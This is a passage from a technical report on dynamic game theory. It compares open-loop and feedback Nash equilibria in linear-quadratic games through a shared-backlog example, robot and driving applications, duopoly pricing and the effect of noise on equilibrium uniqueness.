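Only agent 2's integral contains the factor $e^{-s}$, because only agent 2 has a partner who will react. Each agent's effort is half the harm it counts, so $u_1 = x/m$ and $u_2 = x/(m+1)$. Together these efforts must shrink the backlog at rate $m$:

$$m = \frac1m + \frac1{m+1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m^3 + m^2 - 2m - 1 = 0.$$

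The only positive root is $m = 1.247$. Agent 1 therefore works at 0.802 times the backlog and agent 2 at 0.445 times. With a starting backlog of 1, their losses are

$$J_1 = \frac{1 + 0.802^2}{2 \times 1.247} = 0.659, \qquad J_2 = \frac{1 + 0.445^2}{2 \times 1.247} = 0.480.$$

Agent 1's full rule is $u_1 = x - 0.198\,e^{-1.247t}$. On the planned path, this equals 0.802 times the backlog, but $u_1$ changes one for one with any unplanned change in the backlog. If half a unit of new requests arrives without warning, agent 1 clears all of it alone.

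The table below gives the losses in the four possible cases, with agent 1's loss first in each pair. These are this report's own calculations, and the two symmetric entries agree with Başar and Zhu's formulas.

| | Agent 2 watches | Agent 2 is on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 watches** | 0.577, 0.577 | 0.659, 0.480 |
| **Agent 1 is on a schedule** | 0.480, 0.659 | 0.530, 0.530 |

Each agent does better by not watching the queue, whether or not the other watches. Not watching lowers an agent's loss from 0.577 to 0.480 if its partner watches, and from 0.659 to 0.530 if its partner follows a schedule. If the agents could decide publicly and irrevocably whether to have access to the queue, both would decline. Both would then do better than if both watched, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Random arrivals can reverse the ranking, because an agent on a schedule cannot respond to them.

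An agent benefits from not seeing the queue only if its partner knows, because the whole benefit comes from the partner working harder when it knows that no help will come. Suppose agent 2 secretly stops watching while agent 1 still follows its rule of 0.577 times the backlog. Agent 2's best plan against that rule is the same path as before, and its loss stays at 0.577. An agent on a schedule who secretly looks at the queue also gains nothing, because without noise the queue is where the agent expected it to be.

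### Commitment and leadership

Economists know this effect from markets with two firms. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe two producers who choose their output at the same time, then change the game so that the second sees the first's choice before making its own. The first now produces more and the second less. With linear demand and equal costs, the second producer's profit falls by 44 per cent. It would like to promise to ignore what it sees, but the promise would not be credible, because once the first producer has chosen, the second does best by responding.

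Bertschinger and colleagues also give conditions under which every player gains when all of them have less information. Both agents in the backlog game gain this way.

An agent that follows a schedule resembles a Stackelberg leader, a player who announces its strategy first, anticipating the other's response. Feng, Hu and Huang (2024) define the open-loop version for LQ games in *Linear-Quadratic Two-Person Differential Game*. The leader announces its actions for the whole game at the start, choosing those that give it the best outcome once the follower makes its own best reply.

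This gives the leader more than a schedule alone does. If effort cannot be negative, the leader's best announcement in the backlog game is to start at a little under half the backlog and stop working for good at time 0.98, when 31 per cent of the backlog is left. The leader's loss is then 0.453 and the follower's is 0.773. An agent whose partner only watches the queue has a loss of 0.480.

A watcher sees the backlog but must infer the other agent's schedule from that agent's interests. If agent 2 secretly planned to quit early, agent 1, as the watcher, would find out only when the backlog stopped shrinking as expected. A follower, by contrast, would learn of the plan at the start and immediately work harder to prepare for it.

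The leader's announcement also needs stronger enforcement. By time 0.98 the follower has already done the extra work, and the leader could lower its remaining loss by about 9 per cent by making a new announcement. The schedule of an agent whose partner watches is time-consistent, so that agent would not gain by changing it partway through. Feng and colleagues also study a leader who commits only one period at a time, as a government might announce policy each quarter. They work backwards from the last period to find the loss that follows from entering each one, and then forwards to find the state at which each begins.

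### Three agents

With three identical agents on one backlog, the calculation needs one extra step, because several watchers react to each other as well as to the backlog. If $n$ of them watch, each responds to an unplanned unit of backlog at rate $1/\sqrt{2n-1}$. The rest of the argument is the same and gives these losses, again calculated for this report:

| Agents who watch | Loss to each watcher | Loss to each agent on a schedule |
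|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.385 |
| One | 0.491 | 0.392 |
| Two | 0.448 | 0.411 |
| Three | 0.447 | – |

With three agents, each still does better on a schedule whatever the other two do, but committing to a schedule against a watcher helps less than it did with two agents. In the two-agent case, an agent on a schedule gained when its partner started to watch. When one of three agents watches, the other two both leave work to it, and the larger backlog makes them slightly worse off than if nobody watched.

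All of these agents share one state, so they can differ only in whether they see it. In a group of robots or vehicles, each agent has its own position and may see only some of the others.

### A network of decisions

To find equilibria in such groups, Janani S K and colleagues turn the game into a network of optimisation problems, using a framework from Laine's *Mathematical Program Networks* (2024). Each node is a decision problem with its own cost, constraints and variables. An arrow from node A to node B means that the decision at A accounts for the response at B. Problem A is then solved over B's variables as well as its own, but only over combinations in which B's variables solve B's problem. A point that solves every node's problem at once is an equilibrium.

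The procedure for a dynamic game has four steps:

1. Create one node for each agent at each time step. The node stands for the agent's problem of minimising its cost from that step to the end.
2. Draw an arrow from each of an agent's nodes to its own next node, because what it does now affects what it will want to do later. These are the temporal edges.
3. Wherever agent $i$ observes agent $j$ at time $t$, draw an arrow from $j$'s node at $t$ to $i$'s node at $t+1$. These are the observation edges.
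4. Write down the optimality conditions for every node and solve them together.

Each observation edge starts at the agent who is observed. If agent 1 observes agent 2, then agent 2 must work out how agent 1 will react. Likewise, in the backlog game, the reaction factor $e^{-s}$ appeared in the integral of the agent on a schedule.

At each step, any two agents are related in one of four ways. If neither observes the other, no arrows join them and only the temporal edges remain, as in an open-loop game. If both observe each other, arrows run both ways, as in a feedback game. In the other two cases, only one agent observes the other, so there is a single arrow. These rules apply to each pair separately at each step, so they also cover an agent who observes different neighbours at different times.

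The optimality conditions in the last step are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. In an LQ game, they are necessary and sufficient because the costs are convex and the constraints are linear. Combining them for all the nodes gives what the paper calls "Riccati-like equations", which determine the agents' rules.

### Three agents in a ring

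The paper applies this procedure to its ring of three agents (1 observes 2, 2 observes 3, and 3 observes 1) over three time steps. Each agent controls only its own movement and tries to reach a goal with little effort while keeping a preferred distance from each of the others. The network has nine nodes, six temporal edges and six observation edges. It would have twelve observation edges if all the agents observed each other.

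An agent can influence another agent that never sees it, but with a delay. Agent 3 sees the result of agent 1's first move and reacts at step 2. Agent 2 cannot see agent 1, but it can see agent 3, so at step 3 it reacts to what agent 3 did at step 2. When agent 1 chooses its first move, it therefore has to predict agent 3's actions at steps 2 and 3 and agent 2's action at step 3, but it can take agent 2's action at step 2 as fixed.

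Each constraint in agent 1's problem has a multiplier, which measures how much the constraint affects agent 1's cost. Some constraints describe how the agents' positions change. Others require agent 1 to choose its own later actions optimally, and the paper shows that their multipliers are zero. This is why we could ignore changes to an agent's own later effort in the backlog game. The remaining constraints require the other agents to follow their rules, for instance that agent 3's last action is a function $\gamma_3^3(x_3^3, x_3^1)$ of its own position and agent 1's. Only these constraints depend on who observes whom. With no observation, they disappear and leave the open-loop conditions.

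Laine shows that in a network with a cycle, a node's set of solutions is defined in terms of itself, so almost any feasible point can count as an equilibrium. The observation ring avoids this problem because every arrow leads to a later time step. A ring of leadership could not avoid it, because if robot 1 leads robot 2, robot 2 leads robot 3, and robot 3 leads robot 1, no robot can be the first to announce its plan. *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses related networks for robots, some of which lead others, and rules out directed cycles.

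For their procedure, Janani S K and colleagues assume that every agent knows from the start who will observe whom, and that nothing random happens. Under these assumptions, agent 1 can work out where agent 3 should be without ever seeing it. That calculation may fail if agent 2 does something unexpected, since agent 2 may be reacting to a move by agent 3 that agent 1 did not see. Janani S K and colleagues do not discuss what agent 1 should believe in that case. They also derive the conditions for the ring without solving a numerical example, so we cannot tell from the paper whether the agents would do better or worse if they could see more of each other.

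### Does it always cost something to see?

Laine compares costs across networks, but the game has only one stage and the arrows represent leadership. Four players each place a point on a plane. Each wants its own point near a target and the other three points at preferred distances and directions from it. Laine solved 50,000 random versions of this game under each of 47 networks and recorded one player's average cost.

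That player did worst when everyone moved at once, the arrangement with no arrows. Compared with that, moving first in a four-level chain lowered its cost by 6.24 per cent. Moving last in such a chain, after seeing everyone else's choice, lowered its cost by 5.19 per cent, which was more than the 4.64 per cent reduction from leading three players who did not lead each other.

In the backlog game, by contrast, the player who sees more is worse off. This is probably because each agent wants the other to do the work, so an agent who is sure to respond can be exploited. The players in Laine's game disagree about the best arrangement, but they also need to fit their points together, which is easier for a player who knows where the other points are. So the results in the backlog game's table do not carry over to games in which the players mainly need to coordinate.

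The order of leadership can also determine who gets priority. Khan and colleagues simulate a vehicle merging into a convoy under four hierarchies, with the same cost functions in each. The merging vehicle enters behind the first convoy vehicle in the two hierarchies where that vehicle is its leader, and goes first in the other two.

### Views that open and close

On the road, which vehicles can see each other depends on where they are. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning*, consider a car overtaking a truck that hides an oncoming car. They divide the game into periods when the view is blocked, in which the cars follow schedules based on the state when the blockage began, and periods when it is clear, in which they follow rules based on the current state. The algorithm works backwards from the last period, using the coefficients from the start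 of each period as the final penalty for the one before.

This link is exact when a blocked period leads into a clear one, but not when a clear period leads into a blocked one, because the open-loop coefficient (0.707 in the backlog game) differs from the coefficient in the player's cost (0.530). Suppose the agents watch the backlog until a permanent blackout begins. Just before the blackout, each knows that both will base their schedules on the remaining backlog, so each should work at 0.530 times the backlog. The algorithm's link would give 0.707, as if the partner's schedule were already fixed. In both of the paper's simulations the cars start out hidden from each other, so the exact case probably matters more there.

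The blocked periods depend on how the cars drive, so the algorithm starts from a guess at every car's path, finds when those paths block the view, solves an LQ approximation of the game, adjusts the paths and repeats. It found a successful overtaking path in all 75 runs. In a typical run, the cars were hidden from each other for about 15 per cent of the time. In the same situation, the overtaking car drove more aggressively in a pure feedback game and more cautiously in a pure open-loop game. In a second scenario, two cars approach an intersection behind a parked bus, and the car with the lower penalty for changing speed accelerates and crosses first.

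Each LQ approximation treats the blocked periods as fixed, so it gives no car an incentive to move to where it can see more. The method also requires that at any moment either all the players see each other or none do. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil leave separate views for each player to future work, and the interleaved networks later allowed them in LQ games.

Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, had already studied a one-sided case. A vehicle may be hidden from an autonomous car, and it is assumed to see everything and, in the worst case, to try to hit the car. The car must commit to a path until the other vehicle enters its view, and from then on both respond to each other. The car is safe if no vehicle could reach a position from which a collision is unavoidable without being seen first. This is a weaker requirement than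 avoiding every place a hidden vehicle could reach, because the car can still brake or swerve once it sees the vehicle.

The two planners behaved differently at a simulated T-junction where parked trucks blocked part of the view. In one test of the new planner, the car detected another vehicle late, calculated that it could still cross safely, and accelerated through. In a second test, the vehicle appeared earlier and would have been too close, so the car stopped and waited before going on. A planner that avoided every place a hidden vehicle could reach stopped before the junction every time. The new planner also lets a car edge sideways from behind a truck to see the oncoming lane, because a better view gives it more safe paths.

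Being unable to see its opponent only hurts this car, whereas it can also help the agent with a schedule. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent wants a collision and will not make way for a car that cannot see it. An ordinary driver would rather brake than crash, and might well give way. Leaving out that possibility is sensible for a safety guarantee, but it means the worst-case model predicts ordinary drivers' behavior poorly.

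In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving*, the car's path affects what it will see. *A Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game with Strategic Information Acquisition* (2021) makes observation a separate decision. The pursuer and the evader each choose when to take observations, and every observation informs both of them, so cases where only one player observes the other cannot arise.

### Choosing to respond to fewer agents

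An agent may also have a view of everyone and still do well to ignore some of them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies*, start from the linear equations $SP = Y$ that give the agents' feedback rules at each stage of an LQ game. The matrix $P$ consists of blocks, and block $P^i[j]$ describes how agent $i$ responds to agent $j$'s state. Instead of solving the equations exactly, they minimise

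$$\tfrac12\lVert SP - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert P^i[j]\rVert.$$

The second term penalises every response to another agent. It tends to set whole blocks to zero, so agent $i$ no longer needs information about agent $j$. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of these links. In a simulated game with four vehicles, the method dropped the link between two of them once they had passed each other.

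The resulting rules only approximate an equilibrium, because the penalty is not part of any agent's cost and an agent could usually gain by using the information it ignores. Liu and colleagues prove that the error at a single stage is at most proportional to the total penalty. If the exact equations settle to a stable solution far from the deadline, the penalised equations stay close to that solution when the penalties are small enough.

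They then tested what happens when agents observe each other inaccurately. One robot follows a curved track, and two others try to keep in formation with it and with each other. Each robot knows its own position exactly but receives noisy estimates of the rest. The two following robots did better with the sparse rules than with the standard equilibrium rules in about 82 per cent of the trials, and their costs were up to 77 per cent lower. At every noise level above zero, at least one positive penalty helped.

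The largest savings came when observations were very noisy, with a standard deviation of up to about 45 metres on a track that fits in a square 60 metres wide. The standard rules were also computed for perfect observation and then applied directly to the noisy estimates. The experiment does not include an agent that knows how noisy its estimates are and could average them over time or give them less weight. The savings therefore come from no longer overreacting to errors, whereas the agent with a schedule in the backlog game gains because its partner acts differently.

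*A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) leaves agents out before solving the game. A neural network picks the agents that matter most to the planning agent, which then solves a smaller open-loop game with only those agents and carries out its own part of the solution. Each agent makes its own selection, so agent 1 may include agent 2 while agent 2 leaves agent 1 out. Their plans then need not be best replies to each other.

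## How far apart the two equilibria are

In the backlog game, two agents who watch the queue each lose about 9 per cent more than two agents who follow schedules. In other games the gap is much wider, and in some there is none. An open-loop equilibrium usually takes much less computation, so engineers want to know when the gap is small enough to use it in place of the feedback equilibrium.

### Agents with their own states

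*To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the two equilibria in discrete-time LQ games where each agent controls only its own state, as drivers control only their own cars. Each agent's cost can still depend on everyone's state.

The backlog game also fits this description, with a little bookkeeping. Give each agent an account $x_i$ that starts at half the backlog and falls by whatever that agent clears. The backlog is $x_1 + x_2$, and each agent's penalty for it is

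$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2.$$

If agent 2 follows a schedule, agent 1 cannot change $x_2$ at all. It needs to know only how its cost varies with $x_1$. Chiu and colleagues use this to build what they call an auxiliary game. In each agent's penalty matrix they keep the rows for the agent's own state and replace the others with zeros. For agent 1 in the backlog game,

$$Q^1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \tilde Q^1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

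They prove two things about this change. It leaves the open-loop solution as it was, because the deleted rows describe states that agent 1 could not influence anyway. And in the auxiliary game the open-loop solution also solves the feedback Riccati equations, because agent 1 no longer puts any price on agent 2's state and so has nothing to gain from agent 2's reactions. The feedback equations of the auxiliary game therefore produce the open-loop equilibrium of the original one. (The new matrix is not symmetric, so the auxiliary game is an algebraic device and nobody could actually play it.)

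The gap between the two equilibria is now the gap between two solutions of the same equations with different penalty matrices. If the solutions agree, the two equilibria follow the same path from every starting state. This is not much help as a test, because the auxiliary coefficients are the open-loop coefficients, so checking whether they match the feedback coefficients requires computing both.

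The bound is more useful. Let $K_t$ and $L_t$ be the feedback and open-loop coefficients at stage $t$. The feedback coefficients solve a linear system $M_tK_t = Y_t$, and

$$\lVert L_t - K_t\rVert \le \frac{\lVert M_t^{-1}\rVert}{1 - \lVert M_t^{-1}\rVert\,\delta M_t}\,\bigl(\lVert K_t\rVert\,\delta M_t + \delta Y_t\bigr),$$

where $\delta M_t$ and $\delta Y_t$ limit how much the auxiliary game changes $M_t$ and $Y_t$. At the last stage both are proportional to $\epsilon = \max_i\lVert\tilde Q^i - Q^i\rVert$, the size of the deleted rows, which measures how much an agent's cost depends on the others' states. Each earlier stage inherits the error of the stage after it. The bound applies only while the denominator stays positive. In a ten-stage example that compared two games with slightly different penalties, it stayed close to the true difference near the end of the game and became loose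 near the start.

The gap between the two equilibria can be small even when $\epsilon$ is large. Suppose each agent has its own queue and both agents face the penalty $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Each cares as much about the other's queue as about its own, and $\epsilon$ is 1, compared with 1.41 in the backlog game. But agent 2 has no reason to act differently when agent 1 changes its own queue, so plans and rules lead to the same outcome. The backlog game differs because its penalty includes the product $2x_1x_2$, which makes agent 2's work more valuable when agent 1 has left more undone.

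The simulations also show only a loose relationship between $\epsilon$ and the difference in coefficients. Chiu and colleagues drew 10,000 two-agent games with ten stages and random penalties, and many combined a large $\epsilon$ with a tiny difference. They plotted the open-loop and feedback paths for two of these games. Measured against the starting state, the paths stayed within 0.5 per cent of each other in one game, whose coefficients nearly matched, and differed by up to 300 per cent in the other. Further samples included games with a small $\epsilon$ and a large difference, and a dense sample around one of them found many more, some with even larger differences. The gap was also wider on average when the two agents' states followed different laws of motion. An engineer therefore cannot safely judge the gap from the penalties alone.

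### Zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, the reaction term that separates the two sets of equations is zero. The term is the product of how much player 2's action changes with the state and how much player 1's payoff changes with player 2's action. Player 2 has already chosen its best action, so a small change in that action has no first-order effect on player 2's payoff. Because player 1's payoff is the negative of player 2's, the change has no first-order effect on player 1's payoff either. Player 1 therefore has no reason to take player 2's reaction into account, even though it can predict it.

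The classical result is that if a two-player zero-sum LQ game has a unique open-loop equilibrium and a unique feedback equilibrium, both produce the same path. A version for non-LQ games requires a "strongly unique" equilibrium, in which each strategy is the only best reply to the other. *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many applications nobody can verify uniqueness, and that algorithms find only local equilibria, in which no player gains from a small change in strategy. The paper examines whether the result still holds for local equilibria.

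The theorem applies to two-player games with nonlinear dynamics and smooth enough costs, which need not be convex for one player or concave for the other. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the players' costates are equal and opposite, so the multiplier on the constraint that the other player follows its rule is zero. That makes the costates equal and opposite one step earlier, and the same argument repeats back to the first step. Every local feedback equilibrium therefore satisfies the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium, and vice versa.

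If the actions have limits, such as a motor's maximum force, the theorem also requires strict complementarity, which means that a player at a limit would strictly gain by going past it. Such a player stays at the limit when the state changes slightly, so it does not react. For a player who is not at a limit, the argument without limits still applies. The reaction term is therefore zero in both cases.

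Gupta and colleagues also claim that a local feedback equilibrium that meets the second-order sufficient conditions is a local open-loop equilibrium. This cannot be true in general, as a two-stage LQ game shows. A defender chooses pushes $u_1, u_2$ and an attacker chooses $w_1, w_2$, with

$$x_2 = x_1 + u_1 + w_1, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + u_2 + w_2.$$

The defender minimises, and the attacker maximises,

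$$x_2^2 + x_3^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2w_1^2 - 2w_2^2.$$

Working backwards gives a unique feedback equilibrium in which both players' choices are strict optima at each stage. From $x_1 = 1$ the defender's cost is 0.909. If the defender's two pushes are instead fixed in advance, the attacker can raise its payoff by $c^2$ by adding any $c$ to both of its own pushes. It therefore has no best reply, and the game has no open-loop equilibrium. A defender who observes the state would respond to the larger first push, which deters the attacker. The proof wrongly drops the defender's rule from the second-order test because the rule's multiplier is zero. A zero multiplier means that the defender's reaction has no first-order effect, but here it has a second-order effect. If the weight on the attacker's squared effort is 3 instead of 2, an open-loop equilibrium exists and follows the same path as the feedback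 equilibrium.

So an engineer can use the open-loop conditions, which take less computation, to find candidates for a feedback equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but must check each candidate separately. This does not apply to the hidden vehicle in Zhang and Fisac's driving problem, because the autonomous car does not know where that vehicle starts.

### The price of information

Outside zero-sum games, Başar and Zhu measure the gap by the price of information, which is the players' total equilibrium cost under one information structure divided by their total equilibrium cost under another. The players' costs can be given any fixed weights in the total, and if a structure has several equilibria, Başar and Zhu use the worst one. A related measure, the price of anarchy, divides the total equilibrium cost by the lowest total cost the players could achieve together.

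The backlog game with $N$ identical agents gives exact values. The open-loop equation becomes $Np^2 = 1$ and the feedback equation becomes $(2N-1)k^2 = 1$. From a starting backlog of 1, each agent's loss is

$$J^{\text{feedback}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2N-1}}, \qquad J^{\text{open-loop}} = \frac{N+1}{2N\sqrt N}, \qquad J^{\text{joint}} = \frac1N.$$

| Agents | Feedback | Open-loop | Joint optimum | Extra loss from watching |
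|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.530 | 0.500 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.229 | 0.174 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 40% |

The ratio of the feedback loss to the open-loop loss rises towards $\sqrt2$, so observing each other never raises these agents' loss by more than about 41 per cent. Failing to cooperate raises it far more. With 100 agents, the open-loop loss is five times the joint optimum and the feedback loss is seven times, and both multiples keep growing with $N$.

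The gap widens as the group grows because the other agents' combined reaction to an extra unit of backlog gets stronger. Each agent reacts less, at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$ in a large group, but the $N-1$ others together clear the extra unit almost as fast as the whole group clears the queue. An agent in a group of 100 can therefore leave a unit of work and expect the others to deal with it very soon.

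For agents who differ in effectiveness or in their penalties, Başar and Zhu prove bounds that hold when the state does not grow or shrink by itself and the number of players is large. They put the open-loop cost on top, so their ratio is below 1 when watching is harmful:

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{J^{\text{open-loop}}}{J^{\text{feedback}}} \;\le\; \sqrt2.$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, watching cannot lower the total cost by a factor close to the upper bound of $\sqrt2$. Let $\sigma_i = b_i^2q_i/r_i$, which is large for a player who cares about the state and can change it with little effort. The ratio is approximately $\frac{\sqrt2}{2}(1 + m)$, where $m$ is a weighted average of the players' shares of the total $\sum_j\sigma_j$. It gets close to $\sqrt2$ only if one player has almost the whole total. But the approximation holds only if every player's share is tiny, so $m$ is close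 to zero and the ratio is close to 0.707. In a large group with no dominant player, watching therefore raises the total cost by about 41 per cent, however the players differ and whatever weights we use.

An individual can still benefit when agents in a small group watch each other. With two agents, if agent 2 minds the backlog only a tenth as much as agent 1 does, agent 1's loss rises from 0.910 to 0.950 when both watch, while agent 2's falls from 0.0520 to 0.0512. Agent 2 cuts its effort almost by half, from 0.095 to 0.051 times the backlog, but the queue barely lengthens because agent 1 does nearly all the work either way.

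### Many small players

Economists often assume that in a large market nobody reacts to one small participant, so plans and rules should give nearly the same result, which is the opposite of the table's pattern. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008, a reprint of a 1988 article) examines when this assumption is true.

The backlog game can be altered to make it true. Let each agent's effort have only $1/N$ of its former effect, and let the backlog also shrink by itself at rate 1, perhaps because customers give up:

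$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - \frac1N\sum_i u_i.$$

The open-loop and feedback equations are now

$$1 - 2p - \frac{p^2}{N} = 0, \qquad 1 - 2k - \frac{(2N-1)k^2}{N^2} = 0,$$

where an agent's effort is $p/N$ or $k/N$ times the backlog. The last term in each equation vanishes as $N$ grows, and both coefficients approach one half. Watching raises each agent's loss by 0.4 per cent with two agents, 0.08 per cent with ten and 0.001 per cent with a hundred.

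Neither change closes the gap alone. If effort has $1/N$ of its original effect but customers never give up, the ratio of losses is exactly the same as in the table, because the group works through the queue more slowly and an extra unit lasts long enough for everyone's small reactions to add up. If customers give up but effort keeps its full effect, the ratio still tends to $\sqrt2$, because a large group clears the queue so fast that few customers have time to leave. The gap closes only if the extra unit disappears for a reason other than the group's work before the others' combined reaction matters. A fixed deadline or discounting at a fixed rate would have the same effect as customers giving up.

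Mean-field games take this idea to the limit of very many agents. Each agent has its own state, and its cost depends on the others only through an average, such as average traffic or output. One agent moves the average by about $1/N$, and under suitable conditions the others' combined reaction moves it by a similar amount. In the limit, an agent can therefore treat the path of the average as a known function of time and solve a one-player problem against it. The path is an equilibrium if the agents' solutions together reproduce it. Since plans and rules give the same result for one player without noise, they also give the same result here. The bound of Chiu and colleagues is too coarse to show this. If an agent's cost depends on its distance from a multiple of the average, $\epsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, but the bound multiplies it by $\sqrt N$.

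*Open and Closed Loop Nash Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Players* proves the equivalence directly for an infinite population in which no single player affects the aggregate, and applies the result to many users exploiting a common ecosystem.

These results depend on the players seeing only a total or an average. Fudenberg and Levine give a two-stage example with infinitely many players in which plans and rules still lead to different outcomes, because everyone can observe each individual's actions. A group that can identify a deviator can respond to that person as strongly as it likes, even if the deviation barely affected anyone. *When are nonanonymous players negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) considers one large player facing many small ones whom it can tell apart. If the large player sees the small players' actions only with noise, and the number of actions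 it controls stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria converge to those of a game in which each small player is negligible.

### Two firms and a slow price

The best-known economic application comes from Chaim Fershtman and Morton Kamien, who in 1987 studied two firms selling the same product at a price that adjusts slowly. With convenient units and the linear part of production costs left out, the model is

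$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,(1 - u_1 - u_2 - p), \qquad \text{profit rate of firm } i = p\,u_i - \tfrac12u_i^2,$$

where $u_i$ is firm $i$'s output and $s$ is the speed of adjustment. If total output stays constant, the price settles at 1 minus that output. The firms discount future profit at rate $r$.

Suppose a firm briefly produces a little more. It earns $p - u$ on each extra unit, the price minus the marginal cost, but the price dips and then recovers. Until it does, the firm sells its normal output for less. If the rival is on a schedule, the price recovers at rate $s$, and in the long run

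$$p - u = \frac{s\,u}{r+s}.$$

If the firms are very patient, or the price adjusts very fast, this becomes $p - u = u$. The long-run price is then 0.5, the same as in the textbook Cournot model, where firms choose output once and the price adjusts immediately.

A rival who watches the price changes its output during the dip. If its output falls by $m$ for each unit that the price falls, the price recovers at rate $s(1+m)$, and the condition for patient firms becomes

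$$p - u = \frac{u}{1+m}.$$

The Riccati equation for linear rules gives $m = \sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.816. Each firm knows that if it expands, its rival will cut back and support the price, so expanding costs less and both firms produce more.

| | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both watch the price (linear rules) | 0.437 | 0.282 | 0.083 |
| Both on schedules | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.094 |
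| Joint optimum for the firms | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The firms lose 11 per cent of their long-run profit by watching the price. Their customers buy more at a lower price, so consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they do pay) rises by 27 per cent. Making the price adjust faster does not remove the difference between the equilibria. As the adjustment speed $s$ grows, the open-loop price approaches the Cournot price of 0.5, while the feedback price approaches 0.437.

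This ranking depends on the rules being linear. In 1990 Shunichi Tsutsui and Kazuo Mino showed that the same game also has feedback equilibria with nonlinear rules, which lead to different long-run prices. The condition $p - u = u/(1+m)$ still holds at each of these prices, with $m$ now the slope of the rule at that point. If $m$ is negative, each firm produces more when the price falls. When one firm expands, the price falls and its rival expands too, so the price takes longer to recover. This gives both firms a reason to hold back. The long-run price is above 0.5 exactly when $m$ is below zero. It is stable as long as $m$ is above $-\tfrac12$, and as $m$ approaches that value the price approaches 0.6, the price the firms would choose if they colluded.

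Firms that watch the price can therefore earn more or less than firms that follow schedules, depending on which rules they use. The nonlinear rules generally work only over a limited range of prices, so the argument has to exclude deviations that push the price outside that range. But these rules require only the current price, not memory, an agreement or a view of the rival's output. The equilibrium conditions do not determine which rule the firms will use, and the same question arises for pricing algorithms that learn their rules by trial and error.

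## What noise and private signals change

Without noise, the game has many equilibria if players remember the starting backlog, which is the informational non-uniqueness described earlier. A simple kind of rule shows how much these equilibria can differ and why only one remains when the state is noisy.

### One kind of rule, many equilibria

Let $x^*(t)$ be the backlog that the two agents planned for, and suppose each agent remembers the starting backlog and follows the rule

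$$u_i = p\,x^*(t) + r\,\bigl(x - x^*(t)\bigr).$$

The first term is the agent's planned effort. The second is its response to any backlog above or below the plan. If nobody deviates, the second term is always zero, so $r$ has no effect on what happens. But if one agent leaves an extra unit of work, its partner clears that unit at rate $r$, so $r$ affects how much each agent gains by leaving work. The method that gave 0.707 and 0.577 now gives

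$$p = \frac{1}{2p + r}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2p^2 + rp = 1.$$

Any positive effort $p$ satisfies this equation for some $r$, and each such pair is a Nash equilibrium. These are some of them, calculated for this report:

| Response to extra backlog, $r$ | Planned effort, $p$ | Loss per agent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.530 |
| 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

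The middle rows are the open-loop and feedback equilibria. In the top row, each agent threatens to work less if the backlog is above plan, which is enough to sustain the joint optimum. In the bottom row, each agent promises to clear any excess quickly, which encourages its partner to leave more work undone.

Hämäläinen recounts that the early proofs of a unique equilibrium covered only rules that were linear or used the current state alone. Tamer Başar gave a counterexample in 1974, and by 1977 he had found the remedy mentioned earlier, which is to add random disturbances to the state.

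Working backward from the last stage shows why. A Gaussian disturbance can move the backlog to any level, so each agent's rule must be a best reply at every level, including levels nobody planned for. An agent's remaining loss depends on the current backlog and not on how it arose, so its best last action depends only on the current backlog. The same argument applies to each earlier stage in turn. If the equations at each stage have a single solution, only the feedback equilibrium remains.

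In the rule above, disturbances force the agents to use $r$ all the time, so $r$ has to be a best reply to itself. This gives $3r^2 = 1$, so $r$ and $p$ are both 0.577. The threat in the top row fails because an agent would have to carry it out by easing off whenever the queue happened to be long, and it would do better not to. The disturbances can be arbitrarily small, because their size does not enter the equations for the coefficients. However, this result depends on reasoning backwards from a deadline. Without a deadline, agents may still be able to reward and punish each other for past behaviour.

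### Somebody has to watch

Noise also makes it costly not to look. Let requests arrive and leave at random, so that

$$dx = -(u_1+u_2)\,dt + s\,dW,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random shocks, and the shocks add variance $s^2$ per unit of time. The state $x$ is now the gap between the queue and its normal length, and $u_i$ is effort above or below the usual amount, so both can be negative. The work never ends, so each agent minimises its long-run average of $x^2 + u_i^2$.

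If the agents together close the gap at rate $m$, its variance settles at $s^2/(2m)$. When both watch, each works at 0.577 times the gap, as before, with an average loss of $0.577s^2$. When only one watches, the other's best schedule is to do nothing extra, since it cannot know whether the queue is long or short. The watcher then works at 1.0 times the gap, as a lone agent would. When neither watches, nothing returns the queue to its normal length, and the losses grow without bound. The table gives this report's own calculations, with agent 1's loss first in each pair.

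| | Agent 2 watches | Agent 2 is on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 watches** | $0.577s^2$, $0.577s^2$ | $s^2$, $0.5s^2$ |
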